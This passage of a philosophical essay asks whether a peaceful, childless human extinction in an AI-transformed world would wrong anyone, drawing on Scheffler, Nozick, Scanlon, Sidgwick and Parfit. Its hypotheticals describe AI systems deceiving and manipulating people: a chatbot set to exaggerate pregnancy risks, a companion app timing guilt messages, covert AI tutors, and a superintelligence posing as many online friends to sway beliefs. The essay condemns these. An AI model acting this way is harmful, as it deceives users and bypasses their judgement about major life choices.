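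Cancer research does lose value, but Timmerman argues that other projects could make up for it. Suppose a young researcher expected her life to have a total value of *n*. The news makes her research worth less than she thought, but she is no worse off overall if she finds new projects that bring the total back to *n* or more. Timmerman thinks most people could do this, because most jobs already serve living people, and because money and effort now spent on the distant future could go to people in extreme poverty. People would also be free to use up resources they would otherwise have saved for their descendants.

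This reply works better early in a decline than at the end. Timmerman limits it to cases where most people have many years left and the population is about as large as today's, and he concedes that there would be fewer such projects as the population fell. If AI systems had already ended poverty and taken over nursing, there would also be less for anyone to do for others. This is less of a problem for Wolf and Frankfurt's point about friendship and art, because a song can be worth singing even if its listeners don't need help.

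People in a peaceful extinction may also not feel as James's characters do. In the novel, infertility strikes people who wanted children and can do nothing about it, whereas most people in a peaceful extinction can have children and prefer not to. If the decline is slow, their descendants grow up knowing that numbers are falling. Scheffler anticipated part of this objection and replied that people who had always known they were the last might lack confidence in their activities from the start. That is possible, but he offered no evidence for it, and it is a guess about people very unlike us.

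Even if nobody's life goes worse overall, regret may still be fitting. Timmerman describes a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their first visit. They do other things instead and have a better holiday than they would have had, but they are still right to be sorry about the Louvre. In the same way, a would-be father or a paediatrician might build a good life in an infertile world and still be right to regret losing the life they had planned.

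### When a loss is not a wrong

Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, offers a simple model of what the last generation loses. If there are *n* generations in all, the well-being of generation *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*).

The term *p*ᵢ stands for private goods, which a generation itself produces and enjoys, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) stands for shared goods, which it gains when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose private goods are worth 70 to each generation and having successors adds 30. A generation that ends the species has a well-being of 70. If it has children instead, its well-being is 100, and the children's is 70 unless they too have successors.

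Having children therefore only passes the loss to a later generation, because the universe will not support life forever and some generation has to be last. Yet every generation has a reason to avoid being last, and Handfield considers this the most powerful reason we have to prolong the species. He calls it *partial*, meaning it has special force for the people whose own projects are at stake.

The shared goods need not come from human beings. Handfield thinks that cultural continuity is what matters, so our well-being would gain nothing if an unrelated alien species happened to produce the achievements we hope for. By that standard, AI systems that learned from human writing and continued human science might preserve some of the last generation's shared goods. Scheffler was more doubtful. He thought that non-human successors might offer some consolation, depending on what they were like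 and how their history related to ours, but would not seem as good to us as the survival of our own species.

Having a reason to want successors does not give the last generation a claim on others to produce them. People often lose things they value because others exercise their liberties. If all but one member of an old chess club resign, the remaining member loses her weekly games and a tradition she may have given her life to, but the others have not wronged her unless they promised to stay. Scheffler himself did not describe the loss of meaning as an injustice. He wrote that our dependence on future people gives us a reason to care about their survival that is quite different from an obligation of justice.

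Some losses are serious enough to outweigh other people's liberties, so one has to compare the burdens. A historian whose work has come to seem pointless has a much stronger complaint than Carl, who is sad that humanity will end. But if a dying stranger has no claim to Ana's kidney, a historian in despair can hardly have a claim to her bearing a child. Timmerman also mentions an objection from both Frankfurt and Niko Kolodny that the concern Scheffler describes looks egoistic, because people want successors for the benefit to their own lives. On that reading, the historian is asking others to create people so that he can go on finding his work worthwhile.

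Many of the last people would also be poorly placed to complain about being the last generation, because they chose not to have children when they could have. Those who wanted successors and did what they could to have them would be in a better position to complain.

### The people who want humanity to continue

During a peaceful extinction, a minority may want the species to go on. They keep their liberty to have children, and everyone else has a duty not to stop them. If a government obstructed them, the extinction would no longer be peaceful.

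If the minority succeeds, however, humanity survives, so a peaceful extinction requires the minority to fail without anyone obstructing it. This could happen if its children leave or if it starts too late.

Suppose the only people who still want families are forty men and women scattered over three continents. They would have to find one another, and even then they would be too few. By a rough rule in conservation biology, which Ian Franklin proposed in 1980, a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long term. The forty would also need midwives, doctors and schools.

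They can surely claim the freedom to travel and settle together, which burdens others very little. They can also claim a fair share of land, medical care and schooling, as any other citizens could, and this would take little from anyone else where AI systems do most of the work. Donated sperm and eggs would add genetic variety, but donating eggs means hormone injections and a minor operation, so the group could ask for volunteers but could hardly demand donors. It would help most if other people joined them and had children, but they have no claim to that, for the same reason that Ana's parents have no claim to grandchildren. Similarly, speakers of a dying language may reasonably ask the state to pay for a school, but they can't require their neighbours to speak the language at home.

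The forty may deserve more help than a language community because they are humanity's last chance. But this reason depends on the importance of humanity's survival and would apply equally if the forty did not care whether they succeeded, so it does not strengthen their own claim to help.

A child born into a dwindling group may outlive every other human being and spend years alone. Scheffler said he would not hesitate to choose dying sooner while humanity survives over living longer as the only person on Earth. A life that ends in such isolation may still be worth living, and most of it could be happy. But if prospective parents have good reason to expect their child to be miserable, Narveson's argument applies, and they have a duty to that child not to have it.

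### Who feeds and nurses the last people?

The last generation would also face the practical danger of having nobody to support them in old age. Scheffler considered the suggestion that we would dread an infertile world simply for this reason. The youngest people might then be less willing to support their own elders, and the problem would spread through the older generations until it reached everyone.

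Benatar, who wants humanity to die out, takes the danger to the last generation seriously. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018), a hostile essay on his philosophy, quotes his admission that the final generation would watch the structures of society gradually break down, with no younger workers growing up. He would still object to having a few more children to look after the old. In *Better Never to Have Been*, he denies that anyone can have a child for that child's own sake. Since he counts existence itself as a harm, he would say that the new carers are harmed for other people's comfort.

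He nevertheless considers a *phased extinction*, in which each generation is smaller than the one before, so that fewer people live through the final breakdown. He thinks that if creating new people could ever be acceptable, it would be as part of such a phase-out.

If all births stopped tomorrow, in eighty years there would be several hundred million people over eighty and nobody younger to help them. Suppose instead that births started at 140 million a year and halved every thirty years. If everyone lived to ninety, there would be about two people aged 60 to 90 for each person aged 30 to 60, a heavy but not impossible burden, and very few people would be alive at the end. But about six billion more people would be born before then. Benatar has to count each of those lives as a harm, while those who think that most lives are worth living can prefer the slow decline without reservation.

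Capable machines would change this calculation, since the old would no longer depend on the young. Scheffler imagined providing the youngest generation with caregiver robots to isolate what people might mind besides a lack of care. He did not believe that a guarantee of physical comfort would leave them calm about the end of humanity. If he is right, the last generation would still suffer a loss of meaning even if robots met its need for care.

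Machine carers would solve the problem only if they kept working until the last person died. When the last hundred people are in their nineties, there may be no one able to repair a failed system or overrule a bad decision. Earlier generations would therefore owe them carers that stay safe and reliable without human supervision, a much more demanding standard than nursing homes have to meet today. The last people might also want human company, which no machine can supply.

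None of this is a reason to keep the species going. Handfield points out that if the last generation would face famine or war, we have reason to spare them that, but the reason has nothing to do with how long humanity lasts. Similarly, we would have the same reason to prolong the life of the last woman alive as if a million others were going to outlive her. The last people could reasonably reject a principle that let others leave them to starve, so they would be wronged if nobody provided for them. It would be harder for them to reject a principle that let people remain childless as long as they provided for everyone's old age.

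Handfield also thinks that delaying extinction can be the worse choice. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and anywhere else people settle will become hostile too. At some point, all future lives would be wretched. The people alive then would still have a strong reason to want successors, because they would not want their projects to die with them, but it would be better, impartially, if they had none. Handfield calls this conflict possibly tragic and warns that people who want successors may be slow to see that the time has come. If he is right, even the interests of people who do not yet exist can outweigh the last generation's interest in having successors.

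### Attachment to one's own kind

Scheffler's argument starts from people's projects. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes successionism for a simpler reason, that she prefers her own kind. She compares this with her preference for her relatives over strangers with similar traits, and considers both preferences part of her biology. She wants descendants, and doesn't consider a universe full of admirable machines a substitute for them.

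Panickssery does not claim that human beings are objectively more valuable. She accepts that this would be hard to justify, just as it would be odd to tell other people they ought to prefer her family to theirs. But people who each love their own families can still agree to protect everyone's freedom to love their own, and she expects most people to share an interest in the survival of the species.

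Some critics reply that biology also gives us an urge to hurt those who oppose us, and that we should resist it. This shows that a preference isn't justified just because it is inborn, but loving one's descendants doesn't normally require hurting anybody. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt suspects that our desire for humanity to continue may reflect little more than natural selection. Scheffler's answer to such explanations seems sufficient here. He argues that explaining where parental love came from does not show that it isn't really love.

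Panickssery's argument from people's attachment to having descendants is strong against anyone who would replace humanity against its will. Most people probably have some attachment of this kind, and a plan that ignored it would override what they want for themselves and their families. The argument is much weaker against a peaceful extinction. A person who wants descendants has a reason to have children, and others must leave her free to do so, but her preference does not oblige her neighbour to have any. If people stopped feeling this attachment, they would no longer have that reason. Panickssery could regret now that later people might feel that way, but by her own account she could not tell them that they were mistaken about what is valuable.

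### Glover's drug

In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes people infertile but so happy that they don't mind having no children. He asked whether it would be wrong for everyone alive to take it and so become the last generation.

Suppose everyone takes the drug freely, knowing what it does, and reliable machines care for people in old age. (If someone secretly put the drug in the water supply, people could object to being manipulated.) Nobody would then long for a child or despair about the future, and no minority would still want humanity to continue. There would be no complaints based on distress or neglect, and Panickssery's reason would no longer apply.

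One objection on the last generation's own behalf might survive. If Scheffler is right that some activities are worth less when nobody comes afterwards, a contented cancer researcher in Glover's world has lost something without noticing. She resembles people who take Scheffler's own drug and falsely believe that humanity will continue, except that she makes no factual mistake and simply no longer cares. People who think that only experiences matter will deny that she has lost anything, though those who think a life can go worse in ways its owner never feels may disagree. Even if she has lost something, it is hard to say that anyone has wronged her, because she took the drug knowingly and nobody owed her a next generation.

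Glover himself thought that ending the human race would be about the worst thing people could do. He also asked whether it would have been all right for Stone Age people to take the drug. They would have been as happy as we would be, for the same reasons. Anyone who finds their choice more disturbing than ours is probably thinking of everything that came after them, none of which they would have missed.

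## When would childlessness under AI count as a free choice?

Ana's liberty not to have children protects her if she uses it, but it doesn't protect anyone who takes away her chance to have them. If a company or government tricked people into childlessness, those people could complain on their own behalf, without appealing to the dead, the unborn or humanity as a whole. A peaceful extinction involves no killing or coercion, but it could still involve lies, manipulation or poverty, and so violate many people's rights.

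Philosophers usually treat consent as a kind of permission. For example, a surgeon who sterilises a woman violates her rights unless she has agreed to the operation. A woman who never has children isn't giving anyone permission, so her case depends on whether the decision was really her own. Much the same things can invalidate a decision as can invalidate a permission.

### What would make the choice unfree

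Childlessness is most clearly unfree when it is forced. Suppose a ministry that wants a smaller population orders the AI systems in its hospitals to sterilise women during unrelated operations, or cuts the food ration of anyone who has a second child. The patients would have no choice, and although the parents would have one, the ministry would have no right to penalise them for it. Either policy would wrong the people it affected even if the species survived, and some measures to prevent births count as genocide under international law.

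Deceived people are still free to choose, but they base their choice on false beliefs. Dana, for example, asks a medical chatbot whether pregnancy would be safe with her heart condition. It would be, but the operator has set the chatbot to exaggerate the danger, so she decides against having a child. If the chatbot had given the same answer by mistake, she would have lost just as much, but she could blame the operator only for carelessness.

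A person can be manipulated without being told anything false. Eli's companion app, a chatbot that plays his girlfriend, has learned from his messages that guilt affects him most late at night. Whenever he mentions a date with a woman, it waits until one in the morning to write about how much it will miss him. He usually cancels. The messages give him no reason to think the date is a bad idea, and they work because they arrive when he is least able to think clearly.

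China already regulates this kind of design. *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (The News International, 2026) reports that rules enacted in July forbid companion chatbots from encouraging users to become deeply dependent on them, and ban virtual relationships with minors. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) also discusses the rules in the context of the country's record-low birth rate. But Eli would have a complaint even if he never wanted children, so the rules make sense without any concern about birth rates. A government that banned companions to push its citizens into parenthood would also be steering their choices about having children.

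Unjust deprivation can also take away a free choice. Suppose a state seizes a farming valley for data centres and pays the farmers nothing. Fay and her husband, who had planned to raise a family there, move to a rented room in the city and conclude that they can't afford children. The decision is sensible in their new circumstances, and nobody pressed them to make it. But the state robbed them, and their childlessness is part of the harm it did. If a flood had ruined the valley instead, they might have made the same decision with nobody to blame, except perhaps a government that refused to help.

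Preferences designed by someone else are harder to judge. Suppose a firm whose owners secretly want fewer people supplies AI tutors to all of a country's schools. From the age of five, Gus hears stories in which parents are drudges and childless adults have adventures. At 25 he sincerely doesn't want children. Nobody threatens him, lies to him or interferes when he makes up his mind.

All preferences have causes, however. Parents, priests and neighbours have steered people towards having children for thousands of years. If influence alone made a preference unfree, most decisions to have children would be unfree too. A better test is whether Gus would keep his preference if he learned how he had acquired it. If he would, it seems to be his own. But thorough conditioning could also make him keep it, so the owners' conduct matters too. They hid their aim and kept other views of family life out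 of the classroom. A religious school that openly teaches its faith need not do either.

In each example the wronged person is someone who might have had a child, and the remedy is to give that person the choice back. None of the examples implies that anyone has a duty to have children.

### Torres's persuasive superintelligence

In 2025 Torres imagined a superintelligence that is extraordinarily good at social manipulation. It convinces everyone that Benatar is right that having a child always harms the child. People stop having children, and about 120 years later the species is extinct. Torres thinks this is unlikely but not impossible, and adds that equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the AI used genuinely good philosophical arguments.

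That condition matters a great deal, because an AI skilled at manipulation might not need good arguments. Benatar's own argument rests on an asymmetry. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. A person who never exists avoids all pain and misses out on nothing, so Benatar concludes it is always better not to be born.

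Suppose the superintelligence publishes this argument together with the best objections to it. It discloses who built it and what they want, answers questions, and gives people years to think, and one by one they come to agree. The AI has not violated their rights, because nobody has a right not to hear a good argument. That holds even if its owners hoped to profit from an emptier planet, as long as they admitted it.

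Now suppose the superintelligence reads everyone's messages and works out what will sway each person. A father receives the argument in the week of his son's funeral. A teenager hears it from forty online friends, all of whom are secretly the same AI. These people end up with the same belief, but the AI produced it by bypassing their judgement.

Whether persuasion violates people's rights depends more on the method used than on whether Benatar is right. The AI has wronged the father and the teenager even if he is right and they now believe something true. If he is mistaken, the people who read the open argument have made an error, but nobody has wronged them, just as an honest lecturer does not wrong her students by teaching a theory that later turns out to be false.

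One test of whether the choice was free is whether the same method could have convinced people of the opposite. If the superintelligence could just as easily have persuaded everyone to have ten children, people weren't persuaded by the merits of Benatar's argument. Even the open version might fail this test, because a sufficiently capable AI might be able to make a case for almost anything in which no human could find the flaw, much as a club chess player can't tell a grandmaster's sound sacrifice from a bluff. People would then need a second opinion from advisers with different makers and aims, which they couldn't get if a single system controlled every adviser.

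Most philosophers who have discussed Benatar's 2006 argument against having children reject its conclusion. If eight billion people with different religions and temperaments all accepted it within a few years, the cause would probably be something other than the argument.

If the superintelligence is a moral agent, it wrongs the people it manipulates. If it isn't, their complaint is against whoever built it to manipulate them or released it recklessly. If nobody intended or could have foreseen what it would do, they suffered a terrible misfortune, but it is hard to say who wronged them.

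### How people could lose the choice gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over society without a master persuader or a plot. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well largely because they could not function without human work and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but much of their power to do so depends on the systems needing them. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its users asked.

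Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with human influence rather than birth rates, but each of these changes could also lead people to have fewer children.

About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaced human labour, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to produce what families want. A couple who want a third bedroom might have to outbid a data centre for the land and electricity. Workers who are easy to replace also have little power to demand parental leave or shorter hours. And parents who expect machines to outperform their child at everything may wonder what they would be raising the child to do.

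Cultures have always needed people to carry them on. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear along with it. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today, because they had no children and relied on converts. AI could remove this need for people. If machines both create and pass on songs, films and jokes, an ideal of childlessness could remain just as influential after the people who first adopted it had died out. It could then reach the large religious families whose growth would otherwise make up for everyone else's decline. Companion chatbots can also supply more patience and affection than most human partners can.

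States have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens. Many governments now subsidise nurseries and parental leave, partly because they will need the next generation's taxes. A government with AI revenue and an automated police force would lose that reason, and if it cut the subsidies, citizens would have less power to make it restore them.

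These changes can reinforce one another. People who lose their wages may turn to the state for an income just as the state stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain comfortable but lose their influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they may struggle even to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment would probably kill people as well as prevent births, so a peaceful extinction would be more likely to follow relative disempowerment.

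### Nozick and just steps

It seems possible for people to lose most of their influence without anyone violating their property rights, because each step could be honest and lawful. A firm may replace its clerks with software, a landowner may sell to the highest bidder, and a lonely man may prefer a chatbot to dating.

The American libertarian Robert Nozick gave the classic defence of such outcomes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that the justice of a distribution depends on its history. People must have acquired their property justly and passed it on through voluntary exchange or gifts. Any breach of these rules must be put right, but if there was none, "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes $250,000 richer. Nozick thought the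 fans had no complaint about the resulting inequality because they got what they paid for.

Another of Nozick's examples is closer to childlessness. Twenty-six men and twenty-six women all want to marry, and everyone ranks the possible partners in the same order. The most popular man and woman marry each other, then the next most popular, and so on. The last two can marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five, but Nozick held that their choice is still voluntary, because the people who narrowed their options had every right to do so.

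Suppose Hana wants a husband and children, but the men she meets all prefer their AI companions. She has fewer options than her mother had, yet by Nozick's standard her childlessness is voluntary. He seems right that the men don't wrong her, since none of them owes her marriage. But if the companions work like Eli's, the process that left her childless includes an unjust step, and the men have a complaint against the company. Hana has lost something too, but it is less clear that the company owed it to her.

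Nozick's principle applies only if the starting point and every step were just, so it does not justify the seizure of Fay's valley. He also accepted a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may own previously unowned things if this leaves others worse off than they would be if everyone were still free to use them. The owner of a desert water hole, for example, may not charge whatever he likes if all the others dry up. By the same reasoning, firms that came to control nearly all the land and energy could not price people out of food and shelter. But this standard is low, because people with a comfortable allowance and no influence would still be much better off than people in a world without property. The condition therefore permits relative disempowerment, although it rules out absolute disempowerment.

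### Free choices in bad conditions

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1977 that Chamberlain's fans might have kept their money if they had realised that their combined payments would give one man power over others. Gradual disempowerment could easily involve the same ignorance, since people would choose cheaper services and more patient company without foreseeing their loss of influence. But this ignorance doesn't show that anyone has violated their rights. Car dealers didn't wrong their customers by selling them cars, even though those customers may regret the suburban sprawl that resulted.

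Scanlon's account of choice in *What We Owe to Each Other* offers a better test. He argued that we have reason to want what happens to us to depend on our choices, provided we make them under good enough conditions. A person who had a fair opportunity to avoid an outcome usually can't complain about it, but if the conditions were bad, the fact that they chose it is a weak reply to their complaint.

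Ines and Jon are both thirty and would like two children. They used to be translators, but their customers now prefer software. Data centres have driven up rents, so they live in one room. The nearest school has closed, and the government, which no longer needs their taxes, ignores their votes. They decide not to have children. Ten years later they say they never much wanted any, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Everyone who dealt with them stayed within Nozick's rules.

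A contractualist would compare a principle that allows a society to leave people in this position with one that requires it to provide them with decent housing, income and schooling. Ines and Jon would lose a family life they would have valued under the first, while the owners of the machines would pay more tax under the second. That tax should be a fairly light burden when machines produce nearly everything, so Ines and Jon could reasonably reject the first principle. Their complaint is against the government and the people who control it, not against former customers who bought a cheaper translation.

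A follower of Nozick would reply that the tax takes what the owners justly hold. The example doesn't settle this dispute about property, but both sides appeal to the claims of individuals, and neither needs to claim that humanity has a right to continue. I find the contractualist side more plausible when the owners would lose little, but even if it is right, it establishes only a limited entitlement.

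Ines and Jon can claim a fair chance at family life. Suppose they had a good home, a secure income and a school nearby, and still preferred travel and evenings with friends to having children. Just as few children would be born, but Ines and Jon would have no complaint, because having more attractive alternatives to parenthood is not a deprivation. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, explain much of today's low fertility in a similar way, through "shifting priorities" in which parenthood becomes less central to adult life as norms change and people have more ways to spend their time and money.

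Ines and Jon's loss of political influence is a separate matter. If the government ignores their votes, they have a complaint as citizens. They would have that complaint even if they were rich, childless by preference and living at a time of high birth rates.

### Does AI already affect childbearing?

There is no good causal evidence yet that AI itself changes how many children people have. The best studies concern earlier technologies, and research on AI mostly describes its users or proposes ways it might affect fertility.

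Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026), in *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, used population registers from 1994 to 2017, covering more than six million childless women and men, and measured how far industrial robots had spread in each person's industry. A slump in an industry might affect both its use of robots and its workers' family plans, so they also used the spread of robots in the same industries in Finland to isolate the part of the change in robot use that came from technology.

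Among people still in work, the average effect of robot use on first births was close to zero. Among those who had left jobs in robot-using industries and were out of work, an increase of one standard deviation in robot use lowered the rate of first births by 12% for women and 17% for men, though the estimate for women is too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the simpler analysis without the Finnish data, greater robot use was associated with a 6% lower rate of first births among working men with basic education and a 5% higher rate among those with degrees.

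Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots explain little of Sweden's recent fall in fertility. They predict that generative AI will delay parenthood further, because it may take the entry-level jobs in which young people start their careers. Losing a job to a machine could affect family plans more in countries without Sweden's generous unemployment benefits.

Smartphones appear to have had a larger effect. From June 2007 to February 2011, AT&T was the only American network that sold the iPhone, so people in areas with good AT&T coverage could use it earlier. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, compared births in areas with better and worse AT&T coverage. They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller reductions at older ages. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which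 could not yet sell the phone, had no such effect. They calculate that the iPhone accounts for 33–52% of the decline in the American birth rate among women aged 15 to 44.

The demographer Jennifer Beam Dowd says this work is careful but is not convinced, since so large a claim needs extraordinary evidence. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that phones made anyone less free. Many teenage pregnancies are unplanned, and a girl who spends more evenings at home with her phone and doesn't become pregnant at 17 may be glad of it later.

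Companion chatbots might have a more direct effect, but the evidence is much weaker. *Digital Desire*, by Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi, reviews 32 studies of relationships with AI, most of whose participants were in their twenties and thirties. The studies report comfort and stress relief, but also dependence, withdrawal and less motivation to find a human partner. Some users want children with their AI partner, and a few describe the partner as pregnant. Grace and colleagues say only that such changes may plausibly affect reproduction, and call for studies that follow people over time. Without such studies, it is hard to know whether chatbots draw people away from dating or appeal mainly to people who had already given up on it.

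Expectations about AI could affect decisions about having children even before any jobs disappear, because people who feel insecure tend to postpone long commitments. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* reports that 73% of American adults under 30 surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. This shows that the worry has spread, but not that it has led anyone to have fewer children.

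AI might also raise birth rates. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, discusses better fertility treatment, more flexible work and machines that do the housework. In a survey she cites, 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain estimated that within ten years automation could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks, though only 28% of the time they spend on care. She leaves open whether AI will raise or lower fertility overall. *Artificial intelligence and population growth*, a preprint on Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020, found that a doubling of AI development was associated with population growth about 0.24 percentage points higher. But prosperous cities tend both to adopt AI and to attract young adults, so this is poor evidence that AI leads people to have children.

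### What an individualist can already condemn

Most of the wrongs described here don't depend on how many births they prevent, so an individualist can object to them without better data on births. A company wrongs its users if it designs an AI companion to make them feel guilty about seeing other people, even if all of those users later marry and have large families. The same is true of a firm that secretly trains children to dislike family life, or an operator whose chatbot lies about the risks of pregnancy.

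Economic causes of childlessness are harder to judge. Anyone who respects property can condemn a state that takes people's homes without compensation, and Nozick's condition on ownership rules out a monopoly on land and energy that leaves people unable to live. One needs a stronger view of what people owe one another, such as Scanlon's, to condemn a society that merely lets wages vanish and rents rise until ordinary people can't afford children. On that view, Ines and Jon have a claim to a share of what the machines produce. Citizens can also object when automation makes their votes meaningless, whatever they think about children.

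Fear of the future falls between these cases. If a company exaggerates how soon its products will make human work worthless, and people decide not to have children because they believe it, the company has misled them about one of the most important decisions of their lives. If the company is telling the truth, their decision may be well informed, and any complaint they have is about the danger or hardship the company is imposing on them.

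None of these objections would apply in an honest, fair and well-governed society. Its citizens would have secure incomes, real votes and AI companions that encouraged them to see their friends, and they could still have an average of 1.2 children because they enjoyed their lives as they were. They would slowly die out, but none of them could complain about the conditions in which they had chosen.

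## If each person may refuse to have children, may everyone?

Even if each person in a fair and honest society may stay childless, it does not follow that everyone may. Any one nurse on a ward can take Christmas Day off if the others are working, but if all of them take it off, they wrong the patients. On Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, a universal refusal to have children need be no worse than one person's refusal, whereas Sidgwick thought a universal refusal was incomparably worse.

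### Sidgwick on celibacy

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick called a universal refusal to propagate the species "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. He added that this assumes, as most people do, that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. Yet he accepted the common opinion that a person may choose celibacy simply to be happier. He also remarked that people do not positively blame a celibate man, though they may despise him a little unless he has some noble purpose.

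Sidgwick reconciled the two judgements by noting that an act can be harmless when one person does it and disastrous when everyone does. An army crossing a bridge may break it, but a single traveller's crossing doesn't tend to destroy it. He agreed with Kant that if an act is right for one person, it must be right for everyone in the same position. But he thought that a person's position can include the belief that few others will do the same. So, on his view, people may remain celibate as long as they have good reason to expect that most others won't.

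A liar could offer the same excuse, since one lie does little damage while most people tell the truth. Sidgwick replied that people refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong, so this restraint would disappear if everyone agreed that lying was acceptable. The desire to marry doesn't depend on believing that one must, so most people will still want to marry and have children even if everyone knows that celibacy is permissible.

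Sidgwick's reason for excusing the childless therefore holds only if he is right that enough other people will have children. He wrote at a time when people seemed, if anything, too inclined to have them. Contraception has since let people have love and marriage without having children, so the desire to marry no longer guarantees enough births.

Even if it would be the greatest of crimes for everyone to refuse to have children, that would not make each childless person guilty of it. If Ana refuses, her children will not be born, but the rest of the decline results from billions of other people's decisions. A utilitarian would have to compare the happiness her children would have had with the burdens that having them would place on her and others. Their happiness gives her a reason to have them only if it is good to create happy people, which Narveson denied.

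### What if everyone did that?

People often object to littering or fare-dodging by asking "What if everyone did that?" Immanuel Kant develops the same thought in his *formula of universal law*, according to which it is wrong to act on a maxim (roughly, the policy or aim on which someone acts) unless you could rationally will it to be a universal law.

In his Tanner Lectures, Parfit (2002) separates two tests that Kant used. Under the first, it is wrong to act on a maxim if nobody could succeed in acting on it once everyone accepted it. Kant's best example is a promise that the speaker doesn't intend to keep. If everyone thought such promises were acceptable, they wouldn't work, because nobody would believe them. Plain childlessness passes this test, because everyone alive could stay childless without preventing anyone else from doing so. But someone who stays childless to have more time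 to work for humanity's future would fail it, because if everyone did the same, humanity would have no future. Parfit thinks this person clearly does nothing wrong, so he counts the example against the test.

Under the second test, you ask whether you could rationally will that everyone act on the maxim. In 2011 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers suggested that this gives us all a duty to have children, since otherwise the last generation would be old and ill with nobody younger to look after them. Few people could want that for themselves, but reliable machine carers would remove the problem. Parfit points out that assuming the act is wrong when we apply the test would make the argument circular. He asks instead whether a world where everyone did it would be worse for the person making the choice.

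The answer may then differ from person to person. A historian who needs successors to find his work worthwhile could not will that everyone be childless, but someone who lives for her friends and her garden perhaps could. It would be strange if childlessness were wrong for him but permissible for her. A Kantian might reply that no rational being could will the end of all rational beings. But that reply seems to rely on the belief that humanity is valuable, and the test was supposed to work without it.

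The second test works better against having too many children than against having none. Parfit lists overpopulation with pollution and overfishing as cases where each act barely affects any one person, but all the acts together greatly burden everyone. Nobody could rationally will such burdens on themselves. It is much less clear that the living would bear a comparable burden in a peaceful extinction if machines cared for them well.

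### Doctors, dentists and conditional maxims

A standard reply to "What if everyone did that?" is that this test would also rule out harmless choices. If everyone became a doctor, nobody would grow food and everyone would starve, but this is no reason not to study medicine. Parfit uses the same example against the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who suggests that Kant required us to act on maxims that everyone could successfully act on. We can't all become doctors, and those who do may take places that others wanted, but they do nothing wrong.

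One can defend the test by adding conditions to the maxim. A medical student's full maxim is probably something like "become a doctor if people need more doctors and I can make a living at it". If everyone adopted it, some people would become doctors, and the rest would see that there were enough and do something else. *Parfit and Kant on Moral Dilemmas (II)* (2012), a commentary on a draft of one of Parfit's books, discusses a similar defence by the philosopher Thomas Pogge. The draft's example is people who, like Kant, have no children so they can devote themselves to philosophy. If their maxim is to stay childless as long as enough other people have children, everyone could will it.

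Parfit objected that someone might hold such a maxim unconditionally. A fanatical philosopher, for example, might refuse to have children even if he were the last fertile man on Earth. Yet he does nothing wrong by being childless today, when many others are having children. Parfit therefore revised the formula to apply to what people do in their actual circumstances. The fanatic and the ordinary childless philosopher would both pass now, though both might fail if humanity were about to end.

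A conditional maxim also has to specify how many children are enough. If "enough" means enough to replace the present generation, the condition already fails in most countries. If it means enough to keep the species alive, the condition could hold for a very long time. At 1.4 children per woman, a population of eight billion would take about 39 generations, or well over a thousand years, to fall to a thousand. Until close to the end, each generation could truthfully say that later generations still had time to reverse the decline.

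People might also all wait for one another to have children. Parfit describes drivers who each follow the rule of stopping on a narrow road until the other car has passed. If two of them meet, neither ever gets home. A couple who would have children if too few others did may assume that others will, and by the time they learn from the birth figures that they were wrong, they may be too old.

In his answer to the AskPhilosophers reader, Pogge (2011) follows Scanlon's suggestion to ask whether we could will that everyone be *permitted* to remain childless, rather than whether we could will that everyone remain childless. He says we could will this permission, because in the world as it is enough people would have children without any duty to. His defence thus depends on much the same forecast as Sidgwick's. If people knew that the permission would lead to extinction, they would have to choose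 between losing the permission and losing the human future. Asking "What if everyone did that?" can't settle this choice, because the answer depends on how bad the end of humanity would be.

### How a group can have a duty that no member has alone

Most philosophers who write about the ethics of procreation ask when having children is wrong, and few ask whether it could be a duty. In *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?*, Gheaus (2015) argues that people have a collective responsibility to have enough children to prevent the great harm that depopulation would cause.

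Plackovic's (2022) main example in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate* is a community that gets all its water from wells, which paid volunteers dig and maintain. One day no new volunteers come forward. If nothing changes, everyone will die of thirst in twenty years, including people who are now children. It seems clear that the community must find some well-diggers. But even if enough people ought to dig, it does not follow that any given person ought to. No particular baker or teacher has a duty to take up digging, since other people could do it just as well and one digger could not save everyone.

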